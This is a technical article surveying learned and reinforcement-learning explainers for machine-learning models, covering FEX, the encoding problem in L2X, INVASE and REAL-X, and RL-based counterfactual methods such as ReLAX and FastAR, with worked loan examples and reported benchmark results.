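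FEX has a target of its own. If a mask m keeps K features and the model's output on the masked input is f(m ⊙ x), each kept feature gets an equal share, f(m ⊙ x) / K. A feature's attribution is the sum of its shares over every mask that keeps it:

φᵢ(x) = Σ f(m ⊙ x) / K, over all masks with mᵢ = 1

Hiding a feature sets it to zero, which means "no" in the loan table. The formula would divide by zero for the mask that hides every feature, so the example below gives that mask a reward of zero.

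| Features kept | Model's output | Output divided by number kept | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| debt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 24% |
| both | 0.9 | 0.45 | 36% |

Income's attribution is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and debt's is 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75. Only the ratio between them matters, because FEX treats attributions as correct up to a scaling factor.

The equal split is a questionable starting point because it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In the earlier example, where the model uses only income and returns 0.9 or 0.2, debt would get 0.2 from the mask that keeps only debt and 0.45 from the mask that keeps both features. Its total would be 0.65, against 1.35 for income, or about a third of the credit. Shapley values with the same baseline would give debt zero.

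An image divided into 196 patches has far too many masks to add up, so Pan and colleagues restate the target as a probability. If we draw masks at random, each with a probability equal to its share in the last column, income appears in 76% of them and debt in 60%, the same ratio as 0.95 to 0.75. If a network could learn to draw masks this way, each feature's attribution would be how often the network kept it.

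FEX sets this up as a reinforcement learning problem:

- The state is the input, which stays the same throughout.
- An action is a whole mask.
- The reward is the model's output on the masked input divided by the number of features kept.
- The policy is a network that gives each feature a probability of being kept, with an independent coin flip (a Bernoulli distribution) for each.

After training, the explainer outputs the probabilities themselves as the attribution scores, so it doesn't need to draw any masks. During training, no mask affects the next one, so the agent has nothing to plan. Pan and colleagues use "trajectory" to mean a handful of separate draws for the same input, and five draws worked as well as ten.

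Training raises the probability of masks that do better than expected. A second network learns to predict the average reward for each input, and the advantage of a mask is its reward minus that average. If the policy starts by keeping each feature half the time, the average reward for the loan applicant is 0.3125. The advantage is 0.1875 for keeping only income, 0.1375 for keeping both features, −0.0125 for keeping only debt and −0.3125 for hiding both, so the policy moves towards the first two masks.

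Large updates can make a policy much worse, so FEX uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. PPO divides a mask's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio differs from 1 by more than a set amount in the direction the advantage favours, the mask no longer affects the update.

The full loss adds three terms to the PPO loss. One trains the network that predicts the average reward, and another rewards entropy, the randomness of the policy. The third is a KL term for classifiers with many classes, where FEX has a separate set of scores for each class. It compares the overall level of each set with the model's probability for that class. If the lender's model gives approval 0.9 and refusal 0.1, the geometric mean of the approval scores should be nine times that of the refusal scores. The term doesn't affect the relative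 scores of income and debt within either set.

Pan and colleagues needed the KL term because each training image trains the explainer only on the class the model predicts for that image. Without it, the explainer highlighted much the same regions for "golden retriever" and "Siamese cat" in a picture where these were the model's top two predictions.

### Why the best policy is not the target

FEX is supposed to learn the probabilities 0.76 and 0.60, but its reward favours something else. If the policy keeps income with probability a and debt with probability d, its expected reward is

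0.5a + 0.3d − 0.35ad

The target probabilities give a reward of 0.40. Always keeping both features gives 0.45, and always keeping income alone gives 0.5, the highest possible. A policy that maximised the reward would therefore score income at 1 and debt at 0.

The same is true beyond the loan table. The expected reward is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed, so some policy that always picks the same mask is always among the best. Pan and colleagues reason that the policy can concentrate on the most probable masks because an average depends mostly on those. But a policy that draws only the most rewarding mask doesn't show how to divide the rest of the credit. Dividing by the number of features also favours very short masks. Adding debt to a mask that contains only income would raise the reward only if it more than doubled the output, from 0.5 to above 1, which is impossible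 for a probability.

The entropy term has the opposite effect, because entropy is highest when the policy keeps each feature half the time. The next table shows the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy, for different weights on the entropy.

| Weight on entropy | Probability of keeping income | Probability of keeping debt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
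| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Target | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A weight of 0.4 happens to give almost the right ratio with these numbers, but no weight gives both target probabilities. Pan and colleagues used 0.00001. An entropy term that small may help the policy explore early in training, but it can't stop the policy from settling on one mask. In principle, it would be better to maximise the average *logarithm* of the reward plus the entropy, with equal weight on each. This leads to exactly the target distribution if the policy can represent it. Independent coin flips can't represent it, because keeping the features with probabilities of 0.76 and 0.60 would hide both about 10% of the time, and the target never hides both.

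Training probably stops well before the explainer reaches the best policy. In the loan example, the probability of keeping debt starts at one half, rises at first, and begins to fall only once the probability of keeping income has passed 0.86. If training stopped before then, the explainer would give both features sensible, graded scores. Pan and colleagues trained theirs for a single pass through the data, and one network had to serve more than a million images, which also makes extreme scores less likely. If training does stop early, the quality of the explanations depends partly on when it stops, and a developer who trained for longer as a precaution could make them worse.

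### What FEX achieved on ImageNet

Pan and colleagues used FEX to explain a vision transformer, a type of neural network, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. In their main test, they hid the patches of each image, from the highest importance score to the lowest, and recorded how the classifier's accuracy fell. The positive AUC is the area under that curve, so a low value means the explainer found patches the classifier needed. The negative AUC is the area when the least important patches are hidden first, and a high value is better. The other three measures compare the highlighted area with object outlines that people drew on a separate set of images.

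| Method | Positive AUC (lower is better) | Negative AUC | Pixel accuracy | Mean average precision | Overlap with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.817 | 0.894 | 0.659 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.786 | 0.671 | 0.469 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.767 | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.302 |
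| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.816 | 0.859 | 0.652 |
| Random scores | 0.635 | 0.579 | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.324 |

In the headline comparison, FEX scored 0.322 and FastSHAP 0.459, but FEX had 26 times as many training images. Pan and colleagues say that FastSHAP was too slow to train on the full set. Faster training is a practical advantage for FEX, but the difference in training data means that the two figures don't compare the training objectives fairly. When both were trained on 50,000 images, FEX was still clearly better on positive AUC and slightly better on pixel accuracy, but slightly worse on the other three measures. AttLRP, which uses the transformer's internals and needs no training, came close to the best version of FEX on most measures, but FEX also works on models whose internals are hidden.

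FEX took 7.0 seconds to explain 1,000 images, FastSHAP took 11.6 and RISE took 260. RISE averages many random masks, weighted by the output each one produces. Here it used only 100 masks per image, while users often run several thousand, so it was faster and probably less accurate than usual. Training FEX took about five hours on one graphics processor. At these speeds, FEX would take less total time than RISE only after roughly 70,000 images.

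The main test also resembles FEX's training, since both hide patches of an image and check the classifier's output. If the classifier reacts oddly to half-blank images, an explainer could learn those oddities and score well without having found what the classifier uses in whole photographs. The comparison with outlines avoids this problem, but it measures plausibility. If a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, a faithful explainer would score badly because the snow lies outside the outline. The comparison does suggest that FEX had not settled on the smallest masks that earned a reward, since a few patches could hardly have covered so much of each object.

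Results were similar on film reviews. FEX was better than RISE, AttLRP and one other method at picking words that, when added back one by one, let a language model reach the right verdict.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that FEX needs a large and varied training set, which a hospital or bank may be unable to share or collect. They suggest training the explainer and the predictor together. That would help a developer building a new model but not an outsider who wants to explain an existing one.

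### Agents that work one step at a time

FEX picks a whole mask at once, whereas RExL, introduced in *Reinforcement Explanation Learning* (Agarwal, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021), uses an agent to build the mask gradually. RExL divides an image into a seven-by-seven grid of patches. At each step, the agent sees the partly masked image and replaces one patch with random noise. Its reward is the negative of the classifier's probability for the class being explained. The agent has 49 steps, so it earns the most total reward by first replacing the patches whose loss most lowers this probability.

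For the loan applicant, hiding income first takes the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.2, for a total reward of −0.5. Hiding debt first takes it to 0.5 and then 0.2, for a total of −0.7, so the agent would learn to hide income first. RExL then credits each feature with the drop it caused, plus some or all of the drops that followed. The published setting credits later drops in full, so income gets 0.7 and debt gets 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.25. They differ because RExL uses only the order the agent learned, and the first feature hidden also gets credit for the later drops.

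The total reward is almost the same as the deletion score that Agarwal and colleagues used to evaluate the method, which is the area under the curve of the classifier's probability as patches disappear. Even so, the version trained on a whole dataset beat RISE in only two of six comparisons, both with the stronger of the two classifiers. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.243 against 0.290 for RISE with the stronger classifier, and 0.342 against 0.275 with the weaker one. Agents trained on one class at a time did better, at 0.216 and 0.292 respectively, but each class needs its own agent.

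RExL took between 1.5 and 1.9 seconds per image, compared with 8 to 20 for RISE. It is faster than random search because a trained agent wastes few queries, but it still has to query the classifier after each step. Once trained, an explainer like FEX doesn't query the classifier at all.

RC-Explainer, published in 2022, explains networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. Its agent builds an explanation by starting with no edges and adding one at a time. The reward depends on the edge's causal effect, meaning how much adding it changes the prediction given the edges already chosen. The agent can therefore find edges that matter only in combination, but the credit it gives to each edge depends on the order in which it adds them.

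## When a learned explainer encodes the answer in its selection

L2X and INVASE jointly train a selector and a predictor to make accurate predictions from few features. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) limited L2X to one of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image.

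The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must be in the pixel's position. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and signal the result through its choice of pixel. The predictor learns which digit each position stands for. When the selector encodes the answer this way, the highlighted pixel explains nothing about the digit.

### A code with three features

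Suppose the lender now approves scores of 0.6 or more, refuses scores below 0.25 and refers the rest to a loan officer. The records also include the age of the applicant's car, which the model ignores and which is unrelated to everything else. A selector that may keep only one feature could agree on this code with its predictor:

| Model's decision | Past applicants per 1,000 | Feature kept | Predictor's answer |
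|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 480 | income | approve |
| refer | 140 | debt | refer |
| refuse | 380 | age of car | refuse |

The predictor is always correct without using any feature values. Every refused applicant would be told that the age of their car was the reason.

A predictor that relied on values couldn't match this. If the selector showed everyone's income, the best guess would be "approve" for a high income and "refuse" otherwise, which is right for 860 of the 1,000. The code therefore scores better on the training objective. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the class, and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under any penalty that grows with the number of features kept will keep at most one. An empty selection can also serve as a signal, so a selector penalized for each feature could reduce its penalty further by leaving the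 explanation blank for approved applicants.

Larger selections can encode more detail. There are 306,936 ways to choose two pixels from 784, enough for the selector to encode how likely each digit is as well as which is most likely.

### Features that only choose the branch

The selector can also leave out a feature that matters for every applicant. The earlier lending model uses salary for employed people and savings for unemployed people. If the selector keeps salary for the first group and savings for the second, the predictor can infer employment from which of the two it receives. Employment never appears in the explanation, although it determines which rule applies.

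In a model that works like a tree whose branches end in different sets of features, Jethani and colleagues call a feature that only decides between branches a control-flow feature. They prove that a jointly trained explainer and predictor do best by omitting such features. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that listed only the heart imaging would omit the troponin result that made the imaging relevant.

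This can happen even when the branches use the same features. Ellinson and colleagues show that it is enough for the model to depend on a feature only through the range it falls in. The selector can hide the feature whenever it is in one range, and the predictor learns that "hidden" means that range. If each of two ranges covers half the records, the selector can hide the feature half the time without reducing accuracy. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution, but in their tests INVASE identified such a feature only about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. This feature accounted for almost all the relevant features that INVASE missed on those tasks. If INVASE had always identified it, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features.

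### An evaluator that never sees the code

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, to predict the outcome from random selections. A coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, so the choice of features carries no information about the record. EVAL-X maximises the average of

log q(y | x_R)

where R is the random set of visible features and q is the probability the network gives to the true outcome y. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the real probability of each outcome given any set of values. Retraining a network on the selector's own choices wouldn't work as a test, because the new network would learn the code too.

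In the three-feature example, a perfect evaluator that is given only the age of a car uses the overall rates and predicts "approve". It also gets every referral wrong, because neither high debt nor low debt makes referral the most likely decision. Its accuracy on the code is 48%, compared with 86% if the selector shows everyone's income.

REAL-X uses the same idea to train an explainer. Its predictor learns only from random selections, and its selector learns to choose a few features from which that predictor does well. The predictor never adapts to the selector, so the two can't develop a private code. To check that any improvement came from this separation, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the two networks together. On the digits, the results were:

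| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% accuracy is about what a network would get by always guessing the most common digit. BASE-X encoded some ones and sevens by selecting few pixels or none. REAL-X scored far higher, but its penalty per pixel was half that of INVASE and BASE-X, so it may have selected more pixels, which would also raise its score.

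On three artificial tasks with a control-flow feature, REAL-X selected that feature for every record. INVASE did so for 38% to 47% of records and L2X for 24% to 62%. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. They made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's.

The last test used chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. L2X's predictor classified 75.0% of them correctly, but EVAL-X classified only 54.0% correctly when given the same patches. INVASE and BASE-X also fell to nearly chance, while REAL-X kept more of its accuracy. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays, shown in an order they didn't know, by whether the selected patches gave enough information for a diagnosis. Rank 1 was best and ties were allowed. REAL-X averaged 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The ranking is strong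 evidence that REAL-X's patches were medically plausible, but radiologists can't see which patches a network relied on.

### Encoding without a private code

Separate training removes the private code, but REAL-X's selector still sees the whole record, so its choice can still reveal something that the chosen values don't. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

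P(y | visible values, the selector chose these features) ≠ P(y | visible values)

Suppose a model gives employed applicants a 90% chance of repaying if their salary is high and 10% if it is low, and uses savings in the same way for unemployed applicants. Half of applicants are employed, half have a high salary, half have savings, and the three features are independent. An applicant known only to have a high salary has a 70% chance of repaying, because they may be unemployed. But if the selector shows salary only for employed applicants, an applicant shown to have a high salary has a 90% chance, because the choice of feature reveals that they are employed.

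The definition also covers a selector that keeps a misleading value because it happens to suggest the right answer. Puli and colleagues imagine a film review that calls the reviewer's day "terrible" and the film "not great". The selector uses "not great" to identify the review as negative, then highlights "terrible", which describes the day, because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review.

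They prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode. They call this property weak detection. A strong detector would score every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, but EVAL-X doesn't. This matters whenever the user wants a short explanation, because it may not have room for all the necessary inputs. The table illustrates this with the lending example. The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to the outcome, so scores closer to zero are better.

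| Features shown | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, plus salary or savings | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Salary if employed, savings if not | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Salary for everyone | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |

When two features are allowed, EVAL-X gives its highest score to the non-encoding explanation in the first row. When only one is allowed, it scores the encoding explanation above every non-encoding one. Two older tests, ROAR and FRESH, don't even weakly detect encoding, because an encoding explanation can get their highest score.

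The last column is the score that Puli and colleagues propose instead:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × information in the choice

The information in the choice is the average mutual information between the outcome and whether the selector chose these features, given the features' values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. The table uses α = 20, the value from the paper's experiments. For any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, the non-encoding one scores higher if α is large enough. In practice, another network has to estimate the information, and a large α also magnifies that network's errors, so a non-encoding explanation could wrongly get a bad score.

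Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test REAL-X on images with four patches, in which a coloured patch determined whether the upper or lower animal picture gave the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the relevant animal and never the coloured patch. In a simulated task with the same structure, it left out the control-flow feature, the one that determines which other feature gives the label, for at least 80% of inputs. REAL-X had selected such features reliably in its original paper, but there it could select more than one feature.

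They also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short film reviews and select every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the film and another for the day, and some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model selected the correct adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one was correct. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that guessing at the overall label rates would give.

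In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) reached a similar conclusion about REAL-X. They proved that a selection leaks nothing only if its probability depends solely on the values it reveals. They then calculated the best trade-off between accuracy and number of features that any leak-free selector could achieve on a small problem with ten yes-or-no features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all beat this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the answer depended on all ten. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as avoiding leakage, but that is true only of the failure they tested for.

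### Attributions that make one answer look too likely

A choice of features can mislead even when no selector has been trained. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which score features for or against one class at a time. A user who looks only at the highest scores sees the evidence for that class and misses the evidence against it. In the paper's example, a patient's chance of returning to hospital, judging from the discharge note, is 55%. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance appears to be 80%.

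The same thing can happen to the applicant with a high income and high debt, who scores 0.5. With conditional replacement, the SHAP values for repayment are 0.24 for income and −0.31 for debt. If an explanation includes only the top feature in favour of repayment, it shows the high income, and people with high incomes score 0.82 on average.

An explainer that uses the true outcome to select features can choose ones that predict it better than the full record does, because the selection itself reveals the outcome. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage. Explaining the model's predicted class instead prevents this leakage on average, but the selected features can still make that class look too likely for some people's records.

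Their alternative, SHAP-KL, credits features that bring the whole set of class probabilities closer to the prediction from the full record. For this applicant, it ranks the high debt first. Debt alone implies a score of 0.27, which is still wrong but closer to 0.5.

They compared ten methods on heart traces, retinal photographs and discharge notes. When the methods explained the true outcome, the top features from many of the class-based methods predicted it better than the full input did. The top features from SHAP-KL and its amortised version beat the full input only slightly, which suggests that errors in the evaluation network explain little of the class-based methods' advantage over the full input. When the class-based methods explained the predicted class, methods that considered all the classes did better on average on the heart traces and photographs, but LIME was among the best on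 the notes. A single-class explanation is still useful to someone who has chosen the class in advance, such as a chemist looking for what makes a molecule kill bacteria.

### A frozen model or a trained partner

Training a selector requires a model to score its choices. This can be the original black box, as in FEX, or a predictor trained on the selector's masked records. The black box is frozen, so it can't learn a code, but the selector may exploit its odd responses to off-distribution inputs. Training a predictor on the masked records makes them in-distribution, but that predictor can learn the code.

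REAL-X's predictor, trained on random masks, is a compromise because one network has to predict well from every possible subset of features. For a problem with eleven features, and so 2,048 subsets, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network for each subset and found that a single EVAL-X network gave similar evaluations. An image has too many subsets to repeat this check.

The value used to replace hidden features can also cause problems. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) points out that replacing them all with the same constant makes the ideal predictor jump abruptly between cases, which is hard for a neural network to learn. The REAL-X paper recommends a constant that never occurs in the data. But when Senetaire and colleagues tried different constants on artificial data centred on zero, selections became much worse once the constant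 was below −1 or above 1.

They prefer to draw several plausible values for each gap and average the predictions. To test this, they put a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing and set the task of identifying the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing was a mistake. When a realistic number of pixels was selected, their method made fewer of these mistakes than filling the gaps with a constant, whether training was joint or separate.

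Hide&Seek, which also uses random replacement values, found the range-dependent feature in essentially every case, even when the features were highly correlated. Leakage is still possible in an ideal version, where the replacements follow the real distribution given the visible values. Ellinson and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the predictor can't distinguish real values from replacements. But suppose each application records an irrelevant coin toss. The selector keeps the toss if it matches the decision, with heads for approval and tails for refusal, and otherwise lets the method toss again. The predictor can't distinguish original tosses from new ones, but the toss it receives matches the decision 75% of the time.

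Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent the selector from encoding the answer in its selection by restricting what it sees. Their method, SUWR, reveals features step by step, basing each choice only on the values already revealed, and it can't take back a feature. They train it with a policy-gradient method, and on the artificial tasks it selected the control-flow feature every time.

The drawback is that SUWR's first choice of feature can't depend on anything about the applicant. This works well for the model that treats employed and unemployed people differently, because SUWR can reveal everyone's employment first, then salary or savings. If no single feature is a good starting point for everyone, some explanations will begin with one that hardly matters. The guarantee covers only SUWR's own predictor. If a lender trained SUWR to copy an existing model, the explanation would show which features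 were enough for the copy, but the original might still use others.

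## Reinforcement learning that finds the change that would flip a decision

Anyone who can query the original model can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed record, so the explanation doesn't depend on a copy of the model. The hard part is finding a useful one. In the usual formulation, the search looks for the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = the desired outcome and x′ being an allowed change to x

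Here x is the original record, f is the black box and d is a measure of distance. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired prediction, and a method's validity is the share of its counterfactuals that are valid. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original record. Most papers report sparsity as the number of features changed, so lower is better. A change is actionable if the person could make it, so a decrease in age is not actionable. *From Search to Sampling* (Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi, 2025) describes proximity, realism and validity as conflicting goals.

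In the loan example, the refused applicant with a high income and high debt only needs to lower the debt. An applicant with a low income and high debt needs to raise the income and lower the debt, because neither change alone brings the score up to the 0.6 needed for approval. If the system returns only "approve" or "refuse", making just one of these changes leaves the output the same, so a search gets no signal that it is halfway there.

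Many methods find counterfactuals by following the model's gradient, but models built from decision trees have no useful gradient. Reinforcement learning needs only the model's outputs. Once trained, the agent can be reused for each new person, while most other methods have to start a new search.

### ReLAX: which feature, and by how much

*Relax* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021; not the group behind L2X) trains an agent that edits a record one feature at a time. The state is the current version of the record and a list of the features already changed. In each action, the agent picks a feature it hasn't yet changed, then an amount to add to it. The designer can exclude features such as age, or allow a feature to move in only one direction. The episode ends when the prediction flips.

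The reward for step t is

1 − λ(dₜ − dₜ₋₁) if the prediction has flipped, and −λ(dₜ − dₜ₋₁) if it hasn't

where dₜ is the distance from the original record after that step and λ is the price of distance. The table follows one episode for the applicant with neither advantage, with λ = 0.1 and each yes-or-no change counting as a distance of 1.

| Step | Action | Record afterwards | Model's score | Decision | Reward |
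|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lower the debt | low debt only | 0.3 | refuse | −0.1 |
| 2 | raise the income | both advantages | 0.9 | approve | 0.9 |

The total reward is 0.8. Raising the income first would give the same total, because the distance terms add up to the final distance regardless of the path. If later rewards are not discounted, the total for a successful episode is always 1 minus λ times the final distance. If λ were 0.6, the penalty for the two changes would be 1.2, which exceeds the reward of 1 for flipping the decision, so the best policy would leave this applicant refused. It would still find the single change that helps the applicant with a high income. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a larger λ likewise gave sparser counterfactuals but fewer valid ones.

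Standard Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action on a list and takes the best, which doesn't work when a feature can be changed by any amount. ReLAX uses P-DQN, a method for actions that combine a choice from a list with a number. One network takes the state and outputs an amount for every feature. A second network, the Q-network, estimates the total future reward from changing each feature by its amount. The agent usually takes the option with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Training moves the Q-network's estimates towards the rewards that followed, and moves the first network's amounts towards values with higher estimates. The program stores past steps and retrains most often on those where the estimate was furthest off.

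Most changes don't flip the prediction, so an agent early in training may go a long time without a positive reward. ReLAX therefore adds a bonus for novelty, called curiosity. A fixed network with random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and a second network is trained to predict them. The bonus is the size of the second network's error, which is large for states it has rarely seen and shrinks as they become familiar. A similar pair of networks measures how unusual an action is in a given state.

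One version, ReLAX-Global, trains a single agent for a whole dataset. ReLAX-Local then trains that agent further for one record, using random points near that record. This extra training removes much of the computational benefit of amortisation.

The tests used four classification datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, sonar signals and waveforms) and one regression dataset, Boston house prices. Some of the eight baselines work only on trees or only on neural networks. Of the model-agnostic ones, LORE fits a decision tree to artificial records near the input, and MACE translates the model into logical formulas. For a large network trained on the sonar data, with at most five features changed, 76% of ReLAX-Global's counterfactuals and 90% of ReLAX-Local's were valid, compared with 60% of LORE's. For a network with a quarter as many units per layer, 90% of ReLAX-Global's, 95% of ReLAX-Local's and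 90% of LORE's were valid, so the advantage over LORE was larger on the more complex model.

In Chen and colleagues' results for the breast cancer network, LORE's counterfactuals were closer to the originals than ReLAX's, at an average distance of 5.63 against 5.92 for ReLAX-Global and 5.87 for ReLAX-Local. This contradicts their claim that ReLAX beat every competitor on every measure. ReLAX was faster, taking 1,320 to 1,500 seconds including training, against 2,100 for LORE and 2,280 for MACE. On house prices, where a counterfactual had to shift the predicted value by a set amount, ReLAX-Global's validity fell from 81% to 70% as the required shift tripled. None of the baselines could handle that task.

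### Editing the whole record at once

*Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) replaces the sequence of steps with a single edit. The method first trains an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a record into a short list of numbers (its latent representation) and a decoder network rebuilds the record from that list. A third network, the actor, receives the latent representation, the model's current prediction, the desired prediction and a list of constraints. It outputs a new latent representation, which the decoder turns into a changed record. A final step forces each feature back into its allowed range.

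The reward for a classifier is 1 if the black box gives the desired prediction and 0 otherwise. The black box provides no gradients, so another network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the actor's output. The critic is differentiable, so training can use its gradients to adjust the actor toward a higher predicted reward. Two penalties keep the new record close to the original and discourage unrealistic combinations of values. The constraints vary at random during training, so a user can later set them for each person, for instance by letting age rise by at most five years.

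On five datasets, each with five kinds of classifier, the trained generator's average validity ranged from 87% to 99%. The random-search version of DiCE, a method that produces several different counterfactuals per person, did slightly better, at 93% to 100%, but on census data its changes to numerical features were about nine times as large as the generator's (1.76 against 0.19). The generator handled up to 1,000 records in a few seconds, while the other methods had up to ten seconds for each record. LORE's validity was at most 26%, far below its results in the ReLAX experiments, but to fit the time limit Samoilescu and colleagues had cut the number of artificial records it uses to a tenth.

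*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to time series such as heart traces. Editing a trace's latent representation helps avoid the unnatural jumps produced by changing individual points. On 13 datasets, validity was high, but the total changes were larger than those made by methods that alter only one stretch of the series.

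### Routes that obey the rules

Advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision, usually called recourse, can involve steps that happen in order and take years, such as earning a degree and then changing jobs, and the person ages in the meantime. *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models* (Verma, Hines and Dickerson, 2021) builds such facts into the agent's environment. Its method, FastAR, has no action for changing race or birthplace and doesn't let age or education fall. If the agent raises education, the environment may raise age as well.

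FastAR trains its policy with PPO, as FEX does. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the desired prediction. For each earlier step, it receives the model's probability for the desired outcome, minus a penalty for the action and another for straying far from real records. For the applicant with neither advantage, raising income first gives 0.5 before penalties and lowering debt first gives 0.3, so if the penalties are equal, the agent learns to start with income. These intermediate rewards make training easier, but they require the model's probabilities as well as its decisions.

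On three datasets about credit and income, 97% to 100% of FastAR's counterfactuals were valid. They changed between 1.0 and 1.2 features on average, and after training, each took less than a tenth of a second to generate. On the income data, a search that always took the step with the highest immediate reward also reached 98% validity, with no training. It reached only 50% on the German credit data, so learning helps most where good first steps bring no immediate benefit.

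### Telling the agent the current decision

Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, test whether including the model's current prediction in the state helps. Their agent also uses PPO. Each action moves one feature up or down by a fixed step. The agent receives 10 points for flipping the class, minus penalties for the share of features changed and the cosine distance between the old and new records. It receives −1 if it runs out of steps, and no reward for intermediate steps.

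For the applicant with a high income and high debt, coded as (1, 0), paying down the debt gives (1, 1). One of the two features has changed, so the first penalty is 0.5. The cosine distance is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, which leaves a reward of 9.21. Neither penalty can exceed 1, so any valid counterfactual earns at least 8, however far it is from the original record, and the agent has far more to gain from validity than from closeness. Cosine distance is also an odd choice because it ignores size, so doubling every feature in a record gives a distance of zero.

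The study used seven datasets of 569 to 581,012 records and compared the agent with an otherwise identical "class-blind" one. Including the class raised validity on all seven, for example from 91% to 99% on credit card defaults and from 88% to 95% on incomes. DiCE and ReLAX reached 100% validity on every dataset where they ran. The class-aware agent changed fewer features than ReLAX on five of the seven datasets, and it stayed closer to the original on four and tied on one.

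Saleem and colleagues say that no earlier reinforcement-learning study had put the predicted class in the state, but the actor in Samoilescu and colleagues' method receives it. With two classes, an episode ends as soon as the class changes, so the predicted class keeps its starting value until then and indicates only which way to push the prediction. This explains the benefit in these experiments, where the agent must explain approvals as well as refusals. If a lender explained only refusals, every episode would start from "refuse", and the feature would add no information.

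### What one query confirms

A single query to the black box shows whether a proposed counterfactual works, so an agent that proposes them can't hide a failure behind a private code, as a selector and predictor trained together can. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, shows why this check is worth running. One method it tested searched for counterfactuals using a LIME surrogate of the model, and on wine-quality data the model itself gave the desired prediction for only 73% of them.

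The query doesn't show that every part of the change was necessary. Samoilescu and colleagues list five counterfactuals for a 40-year-old man with a master's degree, a white-collar job and a predicted income above $50,000. In one, he has a professional job and works 28 hours a week instead of 40, and the prediction falls below $50,000. Another adds a doctorate to the same two changes. A reader who saw only the second might conclude that the doctorate lowers his predicted income, although the prediction flips without it. Undoing each change in turn would show that the doctorate wasn't needed, and would take one query per changed feature. Undoing changes in groups takes more queries, and ruling out a smaller change to other features is harder still.

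The other three counterfactuals lower his education and change his job, and two also shorten his hours. All five flip the prediction, so none of them can be *the* reason for it. Each is one way to cross the decision boundary, and the agent's reward determines which one a user sees. A lender whose reward penalized changes to income heavily and changes to debt lightly would give different advice about the same model. As with attributions, the changed feature may also be a suppressor variable, with no connection of its own to the outcome.

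### Whether anyone could make the change

Verma and colleagues checked how often each method's suggestions obeyed a few constraints, such as never lowering a person's age or changing their sex. FastAR's suggestions always obeyed them, because its environment doesn't allow changes that violate them.

| Method | German credit | Incomes | Credit card defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
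| DiCE, random search | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| DiCE, genetic search | 46% | 23% | 28% |
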